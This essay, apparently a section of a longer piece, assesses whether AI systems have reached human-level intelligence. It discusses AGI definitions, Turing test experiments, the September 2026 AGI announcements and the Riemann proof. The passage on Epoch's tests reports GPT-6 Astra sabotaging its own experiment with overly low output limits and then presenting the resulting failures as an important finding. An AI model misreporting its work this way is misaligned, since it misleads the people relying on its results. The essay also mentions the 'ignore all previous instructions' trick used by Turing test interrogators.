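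Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as an alternative to AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. It wouldn't have to be good at everything at once, and they would use different systems for protein folding and laundry.

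People are still part of this definition. To find out whether a system has exceeded people at translation, researchers need to decide which translators to test, how long to give them and whether they may use a dictionary. The same decisions make other human baselines so variable.

People also decide which other tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues include a task outside the human range only if it has "utility", which they don't define. They mention economic value and agreement within a society as possible definitions, both of which depend on what people want. They say the choice of definition hardly affects their argument, but it would greatly affect the results. By the no-free-lunch theorem, one system can be more adaptable than another only on some selection of tasks, and the definition of "utility" determines that selection.

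SAI also has trouble with the three criteria:

- **Feasible:** no machine can exceed a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because the adult never loses and a perfect opponent never loses either. The definition would have to say "match or exceed", or leave out tasks that people already do perfectly.
- **Consistent:** the paper's summary asks for superiority at anything *important* that people can do, while the formal definition says *any* task. The difference matters, since people can do a great many unimportant things.
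- **Assessable:** suppose system A learns nine tasks in an hour each but takes 1,000 hours to learn a tenth, while system B takes 50 hours for each. B is faster on average, at 50 hours against about 101, but A is faster on nine tasks out of ten. Speed also depends on what a system already knows, which Chollet's measure takes into account and SAI's does not.

SAI is still better than a checklist of human abilities, because a machine gets credit for learning and for doing useful things that people can't. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that Chollet had already made learning central to his definition. They mainly add a wider range of tasks.

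Goldfeder and colleagues' view of SAI is also in some tension with their view of people. They think one kind of system could learn to specialize in either protein folding or laundry. A newborn can similarly become a surgeon or a plumber, and many people mean this ability when they call human intelligence general. Goldfeder and colleagues think the ability is too limited in people to be called general.

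### Mitchell's case for better experiments

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as an alien kind of intelligence. It learned from human language, but she thinks it learns and reasons very differently from people. She doesn't reject comparing AI with people, but she wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't assume that their subjects approach a test as an adult would.

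Mitchell's best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was reacting to small, unconscious changes in people's expressions as he reached the right number. Mitchell describes a similar case in AI. A system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could also answer them without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave clues.

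Mitchell sets out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her talk at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in machines.
2. Test other explanations with control experiments.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
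5. Distinguish what a system is able to do from how it performs on a particular test.
6. Study its failures, and publish negative results.

Her group applied the fourth principle to simple ARC-style puzzles. They asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve each puzzle and explain the rule. When people got the answer right, they gave the rule the designer had intended about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' other rules were wrong, while others fitted the examples but were unrelated to the intended idea.

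This shows that equal scores can come from different reasoning, but the gap partly measures how human the models' reasoning was. The models were given numbers where people saw colours, and in one puzzle Google's Gemini looked for patterns in the numbers themselves, a mistake people couldn't have made. A rule that fits every example is also a reasonable answer, even if the designer had another in mind. Mitchell would reply that it matters whether models understand puzzles as people do, because that helps predict how they will behave in a world full of human concepts. The 70% is also out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since o3.

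The fifth principle can work in a model's favour. When shown pictures instead of numbers, the models sometimes stated the right rule but got the answer wrong because they misjudged the size of the grid, so their scores understated how well they could reason.

### Where a human standard works

The strongest argument for comparing AI with people is that the result matters to people, whatever other minds are possible. Employers choose between workers and machines, so anyone forecasting the effect of AI on jobs has to compare them. The comparison should be with the people who do the job, and it has to include cost. If a translator charges $200 a day, a slightly worse system that costs $2 may take much of the work, while a system that is better than any translator but costs $2,000 may take very little.

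Forecasters also have to compare machines with people on whole jobs. Mitchell criticises what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the "tyranny of tasks", which means treating a job as a list of separate tasks. Mitchell recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would take radiologists' jobs within about five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, even though AI systems beat doctors on some benchmarks for reading scans. This is one failed forecast, and growing demand for scans could also cause a shortage, but it shows why comparing AI with people on one task isn't enough to predict whether it can replace them in a job.

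Comparisons with people also matter for safety, but whether a system matches people overall is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A system that was better than every expert at breaking into computers would be dangerous even if it couldn't make coffee. Its supervisors would need to know whether they could still understand and check what it did, which depends on their abilities as well as the system's.

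In law, comparing an AI system with a person can assume the very point in dispute. Mitchell quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person learning from textbooks. She points out that the argument wouldn't work if people thought of the system as a library. A test score can't show which comparison is right, because it measures how capable the system is, and the dispute is about what kind of thing the system is.

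A human standard is least useful for a theory of intelligence. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, argue that a definition has to cover human intelligence and other possible kinds consistently. People are important evidence for such a theory, but they can't also define its subject. Biologists who judged all eyes by how well they do the job of human eyes would miss bees' ability to see ultraviolet patterns on flowers.

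Tests designed for people may not cover even human intelligence well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* traces their emphasis on language and symbols to the role these played in the history of civilisation, and suggests that this emphasis may create blind spots. Chatbots do extremely well on such tests. A theory based on these tests could explain why someone is good at exams without explaining much about how the same person calms a frightened child or finds the way home in the dark.

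## Whether Turing's question has been answered

Turing thought an experiment could settle whether a machine could do well in the imitation game. Two cognitive scientists ran a version of that experiment in 2025, and a machine won. His larger question, whether a machine could do what people do with their minds, is harder to settle. As of December 2026, the answer depends heavily on which tasks are meant.

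### The imitation game in practice

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes. The person and the system both tried to seem human, and the interrogator then decided which one was the person.

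The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 two sets of instructions. In the plain version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In the persona version, they also told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator took the system for the human.

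| System | Students | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing, because random guesses would have picked it as the human half the time.

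Earlier models had done much worse. Jones had run a simpler version in which interrogators talked to one player at a time. GPT-3.5 passed as human in 14% of those games and ELIZA in 27%, according to Communications of the ACM. Real people passed in only 63%, because interrogators expected the machines to be good and so suspected everyone. When other researchers tried the three-player game with older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

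GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. They were right in 27% of games when it used the persona and 64% when it had the plain instructions. But the forecast set a low bar, since even ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came close to meeting it, with interrogators right 77% of the time.

A score of 73% is also strangely high, because interrogators who couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have chosen it as the human about half the time. They must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Somebody who knew this could have done well by always picking the player who seemed *less* human. GPT-4.5 won by matching people's idea of a human better than the humans did, which is impressive but doesn't make it indistinguishable from them.

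Few interrogators asked the kind of questions Turing had imagined, about chess or sonnets. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions.

The persona also gave the model an excuse for not knowing much, like the foreigner that Proudfoot thought Turing's rules would allow. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in each game. I suspect this underrates tricks, because when neither player reveals much in eight messages, a missing full stop may be enough to decide the game.

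Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for guessing correctly. Any of these would bring the game closer to the harder, "no questions barred" version that Turing discussed in 1952.

### What a win shows

The psychologist Robert French argued in 1990 that the game tests for human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They count something as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters and most other birds fail the test.

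French thought a careful interrogator could always expose a machine that had not lived a human life by asking about associations that people pick up without noticing. Most people would agree, for example, that "Flugly" is a better name for a teddy bear than for a glamorous film star, though few could explain why. The interrogator could ask a sample of people a list of such questions beforehand, then see which player's answers were closer to theirs.

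GPT-4.5's win doesn't refute French, because nobody in the experiment prepared questions like these. But his argument looks weaker than it did in 1990. He assumed that a machine would need human experiences to acquire human associations, but language models can pick up many of those associations from text written by people who had the experiences. They may still miss whatever people don't write down. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The contributor attributes this to judges leaving some of their real reasons out of their written decisions.

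Jones and Bergen agree with French about what the game measures, and call it a test of "humanlikeness". Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a player was human. A machine could therefore lose by showing too much knowledge, which makes losing poor evidence that it lacks intelligence.

In 1981, Ned Block argued that a machine could pass Turing's test without being intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. The machine would find the conversation so far in the list and type the next line. It would talk as sensibly as the programmers, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

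Nobody could build this machine. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. If English carries about one bit of information per character, as the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated, there are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sensible messages of that length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even a list of the possible opening messages would be too long to store.

Block's point still holds, because he only wanted to show that good conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But it is little help in judging real systems. A language model is far too small to store a reply to every message, so it has to work out most of its replies in some other way. Whether that way counts as intelligent depends on how the model works.

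### The case that AI has already reached the human level

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the commentary in *Nature* that Easwaran questioned, answer yes. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can.
2. People judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head.
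3. It is only fair to judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models do at least as well as the people whom everyone accepts as intelligent.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

Johnson, who summarised the argument for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. According to the commentary, the best models have reached the first two levels, but hardly any people reach the third.

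Chen and his colleagues also say that general intelligence doesn't have to work like a human mind, and that it doesn't require perfection or the ability to do every task, since no person has either.

A premise of the argument is that people have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous, the commentary calls the view that they don't coherent, but sets it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. That was an odd reason to give in February 2026, since LeCun and Hassabis had publicly argued about this view two months earlier.

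Still, much of the argument would hold even if LeCun were right, because Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." A reader who thinks people are specialists can accept this and conclude that language models are specialists too. The argument then depends on whether the models can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can, and the answer depends on what counts as a cognitive task.

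The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that the commentary isn't consistent about this. Its definition starts from what people can do, but when critics object that language models have no bodies, Chen and his colleagues call the demand for a body biased towards humans, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice. Story replied that if controlling one's movements is one of the cognitive tasks people do, a mind without a body doesn't meet the commentary's own definition. Chen and his colleagues could exclude movement from the definition, but then a machine could qualify without being able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

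The commentary also has to explain why language models need so much more text than a child does to learn a language. It answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true, but Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so by his definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The commentary's answer therefore works only for readers who already reject that definition.

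### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the step from people to machines. He argues that when a person gives a good answer, part of the listeners' evidence is their knowledge that a human brain produced it. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that a company had spent years making convincing fake fruit.

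Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. An examiner would be less impressed by a perfect answer if the student had a phone. But this only weakens the inference from behaviour to intelligence, and doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence. Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he and the commentary disagree about.

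If behaviour isn't enough evidence, researchers can study how a model works internally. Another contributor to Leiter Reports mentions studies of "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and use it to predict what comes next. The contributor thinks findings like this make it hard to maintain that the models only blend examples they have seen. Such findings are the kind of evidence needed to answer Maudlin's objection, though they don't show that the models think as people do.

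In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection. People designed language models and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, without adding intelligence. Nobody has a comparable explanation of the human mind. To establish that a machine had general intelligence, researchers would need to show that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

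This standard seems impossible to meet. If neuroscientists explained exactly how the brain works, people would fail to meet it too, although they would be just as clever as before. Turing noticed in 1948 that people stop calling a thing intelligent once they can explain it, and Vannacci comes close to making this a rule. Vannacci's explanation is also very incomplete. Knowing that a model learned to predict text doesn't explain how it solved a particular equation, just as knowing that brains evolved doesn't explain how somebody chose a chess move. Leon Bergen, one of the commentary's four authors, told Johnson that people have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

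Two contributors to Leiter Reports raise more practical problems. One asks whether the "it" in "is it intelligent?" refers to a model, a series of models, or a single conversation. The other points out that AI systems use far more data and energy than any person, and compares the commentary's conclusion to firing a cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. Researchers can deal with both problems by stating which system they tested and what resources it used. The second is a fair objection to calling a machine as efficient as a person, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether the machine can do the work.

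*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the commentary, objects to the question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### One claim under six definitions

The June 2026 paper *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how the answer changes with the definition of AGI. It evaluates, under five kinds of definition, the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It also considers the view that "AGI" is too unclear a term for a yes-or-no answer.

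| What the definition counts | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| A place in a classification of capabilities | No |
| A profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacing paid workers | Not enough evidence |
| Nothing, because the term is too unclear | No verdict |

One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another might fill in the table differently. The evidence also comes from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in a competition on Chollet's puzzles scored 24%. The best models have since reached almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3, so the verdict on learning new skills might be different now.

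The table still helps explain the disagreement. Two people can agree about everything a system has done and reach opposite conclusions, because one judges it by how many answers it got right and the other by how many examples it needed.

### The announcements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported Huang's reaction to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

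Both men had a commercial interest in saying so. OpenAI sells access to Astra, which it trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. Their commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for a definition, which neither man gave.

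The AGI Society tried to supply the missing tests by looking at Astra's results on tests that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system uses a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. For Turing's imitation game, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. Astra had not been tested on some of the other abilities on the society's list.

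The society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The combined achievements of several models show what AI can do, but perhaps no single system can do all of it.

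### The Riemann hypothesis and a cluttered chart

Two results from November 2026 show how uneven AI's abilities are. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code ran without errors, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted it. Few people, if any, understand the proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

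The same month, Hong tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Hong and colleagues had explained the method in October. Epoch's staff list what a good piece of work has to get right, and a model's score is the share of the list it satisfies. A model may score 65% by satisfying only the easy items, so the score doesn't measure how much of the job it has done. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered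 to read easily.

Epoch's result slightly overstates how badly the models do. The researchers had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If they remove tasks as models master them, the models will always seem to fail at everything that is left. Even so, the remaining tasks are ordinary ones that Epoch's staff do regularly, and far more people can do work like this than can prove a famous theorem.

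A likely reason for the difference is that computers can check formal proofs. If a system has a 1% chance of finding the next step of a proof on each try, it has a better than 99% chance of finding it within 500 tries, and a computer can recognise the correct step. Nobody has a program that can recognise a good research plan or a clear chart, so the system has to judge its own work, and Astra's experiment shows that such judgements can be very poor.

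The proof also involved a lot of expert help. Torres reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. But AI doesn't always need this much guidance in mathematics. In October, OpenAI had released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

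### What is settled and what depends on the definition

Part of Turing's question now has a clear answer. Machines can pass for people in short typed conversations. They can also do many tasks that used to require an expert, and some that no expert had managed. Anyone who doubts this has to dispute particular experiments or proofs, because these claims don't depend on how intelligence is defined.

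It is also fairly clear that machines can't yet do everything people can. They fall short at much ordinary office work, more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and most housework. These are facts about particular systems in late 2026, and some will soon be out of date.

Whether all this adds up to human-level intelligence depends on how much each task counts and whether a machine has to match people at all of them or only most. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared reaching AGI to arriving in a region with no sharp border. Someone driving from Milan to Zermatt can't say exactly where the Alps begin, but knows they are in the Alps by the time they reach Zermatt.

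The comparison with the Alps shows why it is pointless to argue about the exact date on which AGI arrived, but it understates the disagreement. People who argue about the edge of the Alps agree about where the middle is. Huang and Chollet mean different things by AGI, so a system could easily meet one definition and still fail to meet the other.

### Whether people built it

Turing's universality argument doesn't depend on who writes the program. But AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, so who writes it matters to the question of what people can build.

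In one sense, people have not written such programs by hand for years. Programmers write the code that trains a language model, but the training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Turing expected something like this when he wrote that the teacher of a child machine would often not know what was going on inside it. GPT-4.5 shows that people can build a machine without fully understanding it.

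Help from AI also matters because it lets people produce things they couldn't have produced alone. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says that Alpöge's proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Someone writing 100 lines every day would need about 465 years to type the proof. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together, and nobody knows whether either could have done it alone.

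"People can build machines that match them" could therefore mean that people can do it using any tools they like, including earlier AI systems, or that they can do it without help from AI. The first meaning is a natural use of "build", since people already say that a company builds cars when robots do most of the welding. The machines that first won the imitation game are better evidence for the second, stronger claim than the models of late 2026, because AI did less of the work of making the earlier machines.

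The stronger claim will become harder to test as AI does more of the work of building AI. If a model chose the design of its successor, wrote the code and evaluated the results, people would have built the successor only in the sense that they started the process that led to it.

Sceptics about machine intelligence should find it easy to say that people built all of these systems. Maudlin says of Block's machine that only its programmers were intelligent. If that is also true of language models, everything they write, including the code for the next model, is really the work of people. Anyone who thinks the models did some of the building themselves has to credit them with work of their own, which critics who quoted Lovelace said a machine could never do.
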